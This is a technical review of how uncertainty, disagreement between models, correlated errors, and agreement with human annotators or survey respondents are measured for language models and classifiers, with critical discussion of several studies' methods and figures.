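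A plausible reason is that arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong numbers, whereas correct solutions all arrive at the same one, so agreement is evidence of correctness. A popular misconception makes samples more likely to share the same wrong answer, so agreement is weak evidence there. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness because the score uses no labels, but that does not make the score "blind to factual reality" on every task. Cho and colleagues' results suggest that the clustering itself isn't the problem. In a small subspace of the activations, measuring an answer's distance to the centres of the right and wrong answers worked about as well as a trained probe. Unlike semantic entropy, that method uses labelled examples.

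Consistency is not enough as the only safeguard, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If one model always names Sydney as Australia's capital and another always names Canberra, their answers have the same semantic entropy, so no threshold can reject the first and accept the second.

### Flaws in the tests

A high AUROC may show only that a score recognises difficult questions. Pishehvar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on generated arithmetic problems, using ten samples per question, and found AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A simple rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations, with no language model involved, did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, semantic entropy had a similar AUROC of 0.871, but the number of calculation steps in the reference solution reached only 0.649.

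The choice of outcome to predict can change the result as much as the choice of score. Semantic entropy's 0.871 on GSM8K was for predicting that the small model was wrong, and it fell to 0.734 for predicting that the small model was wrong and the larger one right. The second outcome is harder to predict partly because it is most common on problems of medium difficulty. Both models solve the easy problems and fail the hard ones, so a score that rises with difficulty gives its highest values to problems that both models fail.

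In another test, the label used to improve the score nearly determined whether an answer counted as correct. Staliūnaitė and colleagues included 100 yes/no questions, of which 82 had conflicting evidence and accepted either answer, so a model could not get those 82 wrong. Giving the system true ambiguity labels raised the ratio for semantic entropy from 0.086 to 0.968, but this mostly reflects how the test defined a correct answer. The researchers note that the ambiguous questions were the easy ones here and advise caution.

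Answer length can distort both the uncertainty score and the grading. According to Chen and colleagues, the original semantic entropy work counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, exceeded 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital city of Australia is the planned city of Canberra". Only one of its eleven words matches. If overlap is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it is 0.17, so this rule marks a correct answer wrong. Long answers also have low sequence probabilities, so a score based on sequence probability would appear to predict these errors even though the answers are correct.

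Length can also affect how answers are grouped. Pishehvar and colleagues found that a model repeatedly and correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details each time. The entailment test put the replies in separate groups, and normalised entropy rose to its maximum. They solved this by extracting a short final answer before grouping. The score then detects a wrong capital better but cannot detect the invented details. Goloburda and colleagues checked that answers to their three kinds of question had similar lengths. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on length alone. Its AUROC was 0.54, so length is unlikely to explain their main result.

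Graders also differ for reasons other than answer length. On AmbigQA, a small language model marked 53% of Qwen3-14B's answers correct, while an automatic measure of factual consistency marked only 33% correct. The stricter grader marked "2001" wrong where the reference was "2001 fiscal year". AUROCs computed with these two graders are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same answers.

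Small samples and repeated tuning can make a weak score look good. One signal that Pishehvar and colleagues tried reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63 on 15 questions and fell to 0.50 to 0.53 on 100. Drawing new answers to the same questions could change an AUROC by about 0.04. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tuned the settings of their error predictors on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final results. They acknowledge that this may inflate the results.

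None of these measures includes the cost of computing the score. With ten samples, the GSM8K system cost the equivalent of 16.7 small-model answers per question, compared with about 12 for always using the larger model. Reducing the samples to five left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.865 against 0.862 in the same series of tests) and made some settings cheaper than the larger model. With three samples, the AUROC fell to 0.791.

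### Agents that act over many steps

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. The tests above grade single answers, and Goloburda and colleagues list systems that use tools among the open questions. Researchers can calculate the same scores at every step of an agent's run, but several parts of the usual test design don't suit agents.

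Deciding what counts as an error is difficult. An agent can make a mistake and correct it later, so a score that detects faulty steps may be poor at predicting failed tasks. In a small-scale example, Goel and colleagues' probes detected planted arithmetic errors but could barely predict which ones would make the final answer wrong. A run can also fail because the agent misread the original request, even if every step is a sensible response to the one before. An agent that behaves like the models Goloburda and colleagues tested will pick one meaning of an ambiguous instruction and continue with confidence.

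Disagreement between sampled actions is also harder to interpret than disagreement between answers. To find a train time, an agent might open the operator's website or use a search engine, and both could work. Entropy over actions would be high, as it is for questions with several right answers. Grouping actions by meaning would not help, because the two actions have different meanings. The system would have to group them by their consequences, which it usually does not know before it acts.

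A developer must then decide how to combine the scores from many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, with an entropy of 0.1 bits at 49 of them and 2 bits at the one where it deletes a file. The average is only 0.14 bits, which hides the uncertainty about the deletion. The maximum is 2 bits, which reveals it, but the maximum can also be high because the agent is choosing between two good routes. Multiplying the confidences of 20 steps with a 95% chance of success each gives 36%, but this is the chance that the whole task succeeds only if the steps are independent and every error is fatal. Neither condition holds for an agent that can check its own work.

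Repeated sampling is less practical for agents than for chatbots because actions are riskier to repeat than answers. An agent cannot send ten versions of a payment to see whether they agree, so the developer has to sample proposed actions without carrying them out or run the whole task in a simulation. Sampling proposed actions misses errors that appear only after the environment responds, and simulating the whole task multiplies the computation for a long run by the number of samples.

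Finally, the steps of one run are not independent test cases. If an agent misreads a file at step 3, the next 40 steps may all be wrong as a result, and counting them separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Cho and colleagues avoid a similar problem by keeping all answers to the same question on one side of the split between training and test data, and Dixon resamples whole scenarios when he estimates error margins. A test on agents would need to split and resample the data by whole tasks.

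## Tests of whether disagreement between models predicts errors

Asking a model the same question again cannot expose a mistake it makes every time. Asking a different model might, because if the two give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Developers can run this check on unlabelled data. Some researchers make the stronger claim that the rate at which two models disagree is a good estimate of how often each is wrong.

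### Two training runs of the same network

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate samples of data disagreed about as often as each was wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that this is nearly true even of networks trained on the same data. Error rates alone give no reason to expect this. Two image classifiers that each mislabel 10% of a set of photographs disagree on none of them if they make identical mistakes, and on 20% if they never mislabel the same photograph.

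The experiments compared the labels that pairs of trained networks gave to new images. The networks in a pair differed in their training images, their random starting weights or the order in which they saw the images. The figures below are averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
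| Training images only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the images only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

The last two rows are surprising because one would expect networks trained on the same images to give nearly the same labels. Disagreement also tracked the small changes in error from altering a network's width, depth or batch size.

Disagreement between networks sometimes still matched their error when the test images were in a different style from the training images. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large general image set, disagreement was close to error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

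### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues prove that expected disagreement equals expected error if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. If the labels are "cat" and "dog", for example, calibration means that 70% of the photographs that 70% of runs would label "cat" are cats, and the same holds for every other percentage.

If 80% of runs label each of 100 photographs "cat" (q = 0.8) and the rest label it "dog", two random runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the photographs show cats, which 20% of runs get wrong, and 20 show dogs, which 80% of runs get wrong. The average error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%. The two rates match because the true labels are split in the same proportions as the runs' answers, so comparing a run with the truth is like comparing it with another run.

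Every run labels another 100 photographs "cat". In a calibrated ensemble, all 100 are cats, and the error and disagreement rates over the 200 photographs are both 16%. If 20 of the new photographs instead show dogs, the error rate rises to 26%, but disagreement stays at 16% because every run makes the same mistakes.

In an approximate version of the theorem, the gap between disagreement and error is at most a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. This bound was loose on CIFAR-10, where the calibration error was 0.044 and the actual gap was 0.012 when both images and starting weights differed. The theorem is also about averages over many runs, and Jiang and colleagues do not fully explain why a single pair of networks gives such a good estimate.

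### The reply by Kirsch and Gal

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a much shorter proof. Let p(k) be the share of runs that choose label k. Two runs agree with probability Σ p(k)², and one run is right with probability p(true label). So, averaging over images:

disagreement = 1 − average of Σ p(k)²

error = 1 − average of p(true label)

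The first line is the average Gini impurity of the ensemble's pooled prediction, which is the error rate the ensemble predicts for itself. The theorem therefore means that if a model is calibrated, its predicted error rate is correct. This holds for any model that outputs probabilities, including a single network.

This form also shows that calibration is sufficient but not necessary for error to equal disagreement, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose all of the first 100 photographs in the example are cats and 12 of the second 100 are dogs. The runs then make an average of 20 errors on the first group. The ensemble is miscalibrated on both groups, yet error and disagreement are both 16%.

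Kirsch and Gal also point out that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, although researchers often read ensemble disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In both the divided and the unanimous ensemble described earlier, two independently chosen members would disagree half the time if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, so the rate cannot be used to tell whether the models lack knowledge or the images are ambiguous.

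Kirsch and Gal's most serious objection is that the method is circular. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration does not carry over from familiar data, so it can't be assumed without checking. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same classes from another source. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration therefore tends to fail on unfamiliar data, where an error estimate that needs no labels would be most useful.

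However, error rose almost linearly with disagreement in the same experiment, apart from a constant bias. The objection means that the theorem can't serve as a guarantee, but it doesn't refute the observed pattern, which still lacks a full explanation. A developer could reasonably treat rising disagreement as a warning that a classifier is getting worse, but not as a measurement of its new error rate.

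### Top answers and whole distributions

These disagreement rates compare only each model's top answer. A *divergence* compares all the probabilities. One example is the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common:

distance = √(1 − Σ √(p(k) · q(k)))

Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, motivate the change with an example of three models that all choose the same label, although two give it a probability of 0.99 and the third only 0.2. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, add the reverse case, in which nearly identical models have different top answers.

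| Two models' distributions | Same top answer? | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) | No | 0.01 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) | Yes | 0.47 |

The divergence takes into account how sure each model is and how it divides the remaining probability among the other answers. It does not indicate which model is right.

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether the extra information helps to predict the error of 19 image classifiers on images corrupted by fog, blur and similar effects. Across pairs of models, disagreement on corrupted images is often close to a linear function of disagreement on clean ones, and the same line relates the models' errors on the two sets. Their method fits the line to the disagreement rates, which requires no labels for the corrupted images, and then applies it to the known error on clean images to estimate error on the corrupted ones.

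Hellinger distance gave the best predictions for 17 of 22 corrupted datasets, which the researchers had chosen because the linear pattern was very strong in them. Over all the corruptions of CIFAR-10, the median prediction was off by 8.05% for top answers, 10.15% for Hellinger distance, and 16.61% and 19.62% for the two other divergences. Each measure has its own definition of error, the average distance from the correct label under that measure, so these percentages do not all seem to refer to the ordinary share of wrong answers.

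The divergences were better than top-answer disagreement at recognising corrupted images. At the strongest level of corruption on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.835 for Hellinger distance and 0.795 for top-answer disagreement. But a single model's highest probability reached 0.829, so most of the advantage seems to come from using confidence.

### Confident models that contradict each other

Comparing language models' answers can reveal conflicts that don't show up in each model's own entropy. If one model always names Canberra as Australia's capital and another always names Sydney, their average semantic entropy is zero, although one of them must be wrong.

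Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose *collaborative entropy* for such cases. They sample answers from several models, sort them all into one shared set of meaning groups, and add two terms:

collaborative entropy = average semantic entropy of the models + mutual information between the answer and the choice of model

The second term can give some models more weight than others. With equal weights, the first term in the example is zero and the second is 1 bit.

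With equal weights, this is the entropy decomposition for ensembles, where each member is a whole language model. Sun and colleagues object that averaging the models' entropies merges two kinds of uncertainty into one number. Their total has the same problem, because it is also 1 bit when both models are evenly split between the two cities.

Sun and colleagues tested the score on 200 trivia questions with three models of seven to eight billion parameters each. The score had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.687 for average semantic entropy and 0.716 for the second term alone. With two models, the gain over average semantic entropy was 0.013. That is too small to mean much, because the paper reports AUROCs that differ by 0.014 for average semantic entropy and the first term of the score, which it describes as numerically equivalent.

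The three-model gain in AUROC is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. When the system withheld the most uncertain 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest was 39.4% with either score, and the area under the rejection curve was slightly lower for collaborative entropy (0.121 against 0.123). Both AUROC and rejection accuracy depend on how a score ranks answers, so a large gain in AUROC should also improve rejection accuracy.

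The paper also reports a 39% accuracy gain from using the score to reweight the models. As written, the procedure first puts all of each model's probability on its top answer, then multiplies the model's weight by one minus the entropy of that distribution. That entropy is always zero, so the weights never change and the reweighting cannot explain the gain.

Even a perfect implementation would miss mistakes that all the models share. If both models always answered Sydney, collaborative entropy would be zero.

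### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

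Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer shared more mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after the analysis accounted for developer and, on Hugging Face, architecture. On HELM, a shared developer raised the rate of shared mistakes by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On Hugging Face, the corresponding increases were 7 points and 1 point. Choosing models from different developers therefore reduces shared mistakes, but it does not make the models' errors independent.

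Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If two unrelated models each chose among three wrong options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they would match 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. Such matches are not evidence that the models learned the same misconception from the same data. Shared errors still make a majority vote less reliable, whatever their cause.

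### Adjusting for chance

Raw agreement is also hard to compare across models because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues adjust for this with *CAPA*, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average of Σ p₁(k) · p₂(k), the probability that answers sampled from the two models match. Chance agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly. If ā₁ and ā₂ are the average probabilities that they give to the right answer, and every question has K options, then:

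chance agreement = ā₁ · ā₂ + (1 − ā₁)(1 − ā₂) / (K − 1)

Suppose two models always answer with certainty, are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and agree on 75%. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.65, and CAPA is 0.28. If each model were right on only 50% and they still agreed on 75%, chance agreement would be 0.33 and CAPA would be 0.63. An older measure, *error consistency*, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them only if they match.

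CAPA uses the models' probabilities, but it does not measure how similar their distributions are. Its observed agreement is the probability that the models' sampled answers match, which is 0.4998 for (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49), and 0.5098 for (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49). The first pair is nearly identical and is closer by Hellinger distance, but it has slightly lower observed agreement than the second pair, whose confidence levels are very different.

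Goel, Strüber and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, though both studies are correlational and rely on multiple-choice questions.

The overlap also matters when one model grades another, because a judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct. In tests with nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation of similarity with marks remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

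### Newer measurements

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were, and counted only the pair's agreement on wrong answers beyond that level. After this correction, models still shared more errors than expected by chance.

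The correction uses each model's overall error rate, so it does not account for some questions being harder for both models. Suppose two models get the easy half of the questions right and each get 40% of the hard half wrong, independently of each other. Both are wrong on 8% of all questions, although their overall error rates of 20% would predict 4%. Some of the remaining excess may therefore come from hard questions rather than a particular similarity between two models.

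Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' replies became when compressed together rather than separately, after removing the part explained by byte frequencies. Average excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meanings of the replies was much less useful, as the corresponding values were 0.141 and 0.139. The compression method gives only modest guidance, because its rank correlation with shared errors was −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

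*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on 99.6%.

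The paper adds that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions and concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. That inference is weak, since at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

The format of a test can also produce shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This preference stayed with the letters when the options were rotated, and it depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Two models that both favour "A" when unsure will give many of the same wrong answers without sharing any belief about the subject, so studies of shared errors should rotate the options.

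### Agreement as evidence

Disagreement gives a lower limit on error when each question has one right answer. If nine of 15 models choose one option and six choose others, at least six are wrong. Over many questions, the models' average error rate is therefore at least the average share of models that differ from the most common answer. This limit holds whether or not the models are calibrated or independent, but it does not apply to questions that have several right answers or on which people reasonably differ.

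Agreement gives no matching upper limit, and how strongly it suggests that an answer is right depends on how often the models are wrong together. Take two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right on 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on 1.3%, so about 98% of the answers they agree on are right. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on HELM. Both are then right on 70% of questions and share a wrong answer on 6%, so only 92% of the answers they agree on are right. That is still better than either model's 80% accuracy, but the error rate among agreed answers is about four times what it would be if the models' errors were independent.

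A developer who wants to accept answers automatically when models agree can estimate how often those answers are wrong by checking a random sample. If 300 sampled answers contain no errors, the error rate among agreed answers is below about 1% with 95% confidence, even if the models tend to make the same mistakes. This limit applies only to questions like those sampled, so the developer would need to check a new sample for other kinds of questions.

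## Comparisons with human annotators and survey respondents

Many labelling tasks and most opinion questions have no single right answer, so researchers compare a model's output distribution with the spread of answers people give. Those people are usually annotators, who label examples for training and testing models, or respondents to a public survey.

### Human label variation

In *natural language inference*, a common test of language understanding, annotators decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives a typical result for 100 annotators: 62 choose entailment, 25 neutral and 13 contradiction. Most training sets keep only the majority label, here "entailment". They would therefore record a 51 to 49 split between two labels the same way as a unanimous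 vote, although the split has an entropy of 1.00 bits and the unanimous vote has an entropy of 0. The split's majority label would also reverse if two annotators switched from the majority to the minority.

Human label variation does not always reflect doubt in individual annotators. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked five annotators to judge each of 225 hypotheses twice, first against a caption and then against the photograph it described. The annotators explained each label and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions, average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. Many of those who disagreed were evidently fairly confident in their different readings.

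The photographs did not consistently reduce disagreement either, as it fell on 63 of the hypotheses and rose on 85. For the 170 hypotheses where the pattern of disagreement changed, the researchers compared each annotator's two explanations. In 157 of 850 cases, the annotator had kept the label but changed the reason. Even the full distribution of labels therefore leaves out some of the variation in how people read an example.

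Some variation is error. If one person in 50 labels a clear photograph of a frog as a bird, that person probably pressed the wrong key.

### Model entropy and annotator entropy

The usual test is an *entropy correlation*. For each example, researchers compute the entropy of the model's distribution and of the annotators' labels, then check whether the two rise and fall together across examples. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

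In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight image classifiers from three families and tested them on two datasets. For CIFAR-10H, 51 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. For FER+, up to ten people named the emotion on each of the 3,572 test faces. The rank correlation between a single model's entropy and the annotators' entropy was between 0.24 and 0.35 on the photographs and between 0.42 and 0.55 on the faces. Averaging the entropies of all eight models raised the correlation to 0.36 and 0.57. Disagreement between the models' top labels correlated less strongly with the annotators' entropy than that average did, at 0.32 and 0.42.

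The paper's most striking figure is that on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H photographs, all eight models chose the same label while the annotators disagreed. The paper calls this a critical failure, but the figure deserves less weight because panel size alone could produce a gap this large. The annotators count as disagreeing if even one of 51 people dissented, and 51 people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight models. If every photograph were equally clear, and each person and each model independently had a 2% chance of giving an odd label, the models would be unanimous on 85% of photographs and the people on 36%, and the models would agree while the people disagreed on 55%. The actual figures were 83.5%, 35.7% and 50.4%. The models' shared label was also wrong on only eight of the 5,044 photographs where they agreed and the annotators did not.

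The comparison on FER+ is fairer because the two panels are of similar size. The annotators were unanimous on 28.0% of faces and the models on 56.3%. On 33.5% of faces, the models were unanimous but the annotators were not. Keeping only faces with an average model confidence above 0.95 lowered mean annotator entropy (on a scale from 0 to 1) only somewhat, from 0.247 to 0.156.

Riedler and colleagues found weaker correlations in 13 models that accept both text and images. They compared each model's entropy with the annotators' label entropy and lack of confidence. The median rank correlation was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs.

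Language models can also act as judges that score other models' replies, assigning a probability to each possible score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether this distribution was wider where people disagreed. It measured width by standard deviation rather than entropy because scores are ordered. On 961 comparisons of chatbot replies, the spread of GPT-4o's distribution correlated at 0.19 to 0.27 with the spread of human judgements. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.14 to 0.24 when the model gave scores, but the two spreads showed no relation when it only chose which reply was better.

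The correlation between a judge's spread and human disagreement was weak at best, and it also varied with the quality being rated. On a second dataset, the correlations for correctness were 0.36 with GPT-4o and 0.22 with Llama, but those for complexity and verbosity were close to zero with both. Wang and colleagues found no correlation on a third dataset, where both judges strongly favoured replies in one position.

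The correlations are weak partly because the human figures are imprecise. Kohli drew groups from the 100 annotators in ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and compared each group's entropy with that of all 100. The correlation was 0.44 for groups of three, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. With five annotators per example, as in Riedler and colleagues' study, even a model that matched the population's true entropy exactly would have a correlation well below 1.

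A low correlation is also not always a fault. People may divide over a blurred photograph of a cat because they can't see it well, and a classifier that recognises the cat has no reason to share their doubt. The case is different for politeness or emotion, where the spread of opinion is arguably part of what the model should learn. (For factual questions with several defensible answers, entropy has the separate problems that Tomov and colleagues describe.)

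### Soft labels

Classifiers are ordinarily trained on majority labels, which do not show which examples annotators disagreed on, so training does little to make them reproduce human disagreement. *Soft labels* add this information by using the full distribution of annotators' labels as the training target, such as (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) instead of (1, 0, 0).

Kohli fine-tuned a language model on 2,179 ChaosNLI examples with each kind of target. On new examples, soft labels raised the entropy correlation from 0.487 to 0.643, with no significant change in accuracy. Since the same 100 people supplied the training and test labels, he also trained on labels from 80 of them and tested against labels from the other 20. The correlations fell to 0.425 and 0.577, with soft labels still higher.

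*Label smoothing* also softens the target but needs no extra annotators. It takes a fixed share of the probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With a share of 30%, the target is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for every example with the same majority label, whether the annotators were unanimous or nearly tied. Kohli tried five shares, and the entropy correlation stayed between 0.446 and 0.489.

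He also measured the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the annotators' distribution to the model's, the formula Tomov and colleagues use for their gap. Lower values are better.

| Training target | Least disputed third | Middle third | Most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, 30% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, 50% | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
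| Soft label | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing does better than soft labels on the most disputed examples, but only by making the model less confident on every example, and its divergence on the clear examples more than doubles. An average over all examples would hide this difference between disputed and clear examples.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed model and found gains on three datasets. The correlation with annotator entropy rose from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI, from 0.353 to 0.493 on a selection of CIFAR-10H photographs that included many disputed ones, and by 24% on a politeness dataset with about seven annotators per example. They conclude that models trained this way "are uncertain precisely where humans are". That is too strong, since a correlation of 0.284 accounts for only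 8% of the variation in annotator entropy. Kohli's 0.643 on ChaosNLI accounts for 41%, so the result depends on the model and the training method as well as on the labels.

### How many annotators a dataset needs

The number of annotators worth paying for depends on the metric the developer cares about. Kohli trained models on soft labels, using between 3 and 100 annotators per example. The table shows, for each number of annotators, how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-person soft labels the models achieved.

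| Annotators per example | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Kohli explains that the divergence depends mostly on the majority label's probability, which a few annotators are enough to estimate well, while entropy also depends on the probabilities of the less common labels. If the true split is 62%, 25% and 13%, three randomly chosen annotators all choose the same label 26% of the time. In those cases, the training target has an entropy of zero, although the true entropy is 1.31 bits.

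The same ordering appeared in an exploratory test on 990 conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in divergence but 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact thresholds, to carry over to other tasks. A team that wants a model to pick out disputed cases for human review should therefore plan for more annotators than a team that only wants a close match on average.

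### Calibration against a majority label

Expected calibration error compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, which requires deciding what counts as right. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that the majority label is the wrong standard when people legitimately differ.

If annotators split 62%, 25% and 13% on each of 100 examples, with entailment always the majority label, a model that reports exactly these proportions has a confidence of 0.62. Its top answer matches the majority label on all 100 examples, so its calibration error is 0.38 and it counts as badly underconfident. A model that gives entailment a probability of 1 has a calibration error of zero, even though its output shows none of the annotators' disagreement.

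Kohli's results show this reversal. The model trained on majority labels had a lower calibration error than the one trained on soft labels when error was measured against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but a higher error when it was measured against the annotators' proportions for each class (0.090 versus 0.031).

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with the annotators on each example separately. One of their measures is *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is also the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. The distance is 0.38 for the model that is certain of entailment and zero for the accurate one. They average the distances only after comparing each example, so overconfidence on one example can't cancel underconfidence on another.

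The argument does not undermine calibration itself. If the grader uses one annotator's label drawn at random instead of the majority label, a label given with 0.62 confidence is right 62% of the time, as it should be. The majority label is still a reasonable standard where most of the variation between annotators is error. If a photograph shows a frog, a developer wants to know how confident the model is that it shows a frog, not how many people will mislabel it.

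### The opinion alignment score

Surveys supply larger samples of people than annotation projects do, and their answer options often have an order, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", for example. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced a score that takes the order into account. For a question with K ordered options:

score = 1 − W/(K − 1)

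W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the sum, over the answer options, of the absolute differences between the two distributions' cumulative probabilities. W is at most K − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Researchers average the score over all the questions in a survey.

If people split evenly between 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, the running total of their shares is 0.5 at each of the first four options.

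| Model's answers | Running totals | W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first model gives an answer that nobody holds, yet it scores the same as the second, whose answer is held by half the population. The model that favors no answer scores far higher than both.

The range of possible scores also changes with the population. On this divided question, each running total can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.5, so W is at most 2 and the lowest possible score is 0.5. If everyone had answered 1 instead, a model could score anything from 0 to 1, and random answers would score 0.5. An average over a survey can therefore mix questions where 0.5 is the worst possible score with questions where it is the score for guessing.

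The score is still useful because it allows comparisons on a scale that no one could manage by reading replies. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares eight models with the populations of 66 countries and regions on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. The score also has the advantage of taking the order of the answer options into account. If everyone in a country answers "strongly agree", a model that always answers "agree" is closer to them than one that always answers "strongly disagree". Total variation distance gives both models the worst possible value, but the Wasserstein distance puts the first much closer.

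### Apparent alignment from near-uniform answers

The high score for random answers matters because some models answer almost at random. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave dozens of models questions from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. The models' choices depended heavily on the order and letters of the options. For instance, they tended to choose "A". When the researchers randomised the order and averaged the results, the answers were close to uniform. A model that always picks the first option looks certain in any single test but picks each answer equally often across all orderings.

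A model that gives near-uniform answers can appear aligned with particular groups. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question. It scores 1 for a group that splits 50-50 and 0.7 for a group that splits 80-20, so it seems to represent the first group better. It would also score 0.7 if the second group had split 20-80. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models consistently appeared closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. That even spread explains the apparent alignment more simply than a shared outlook does.

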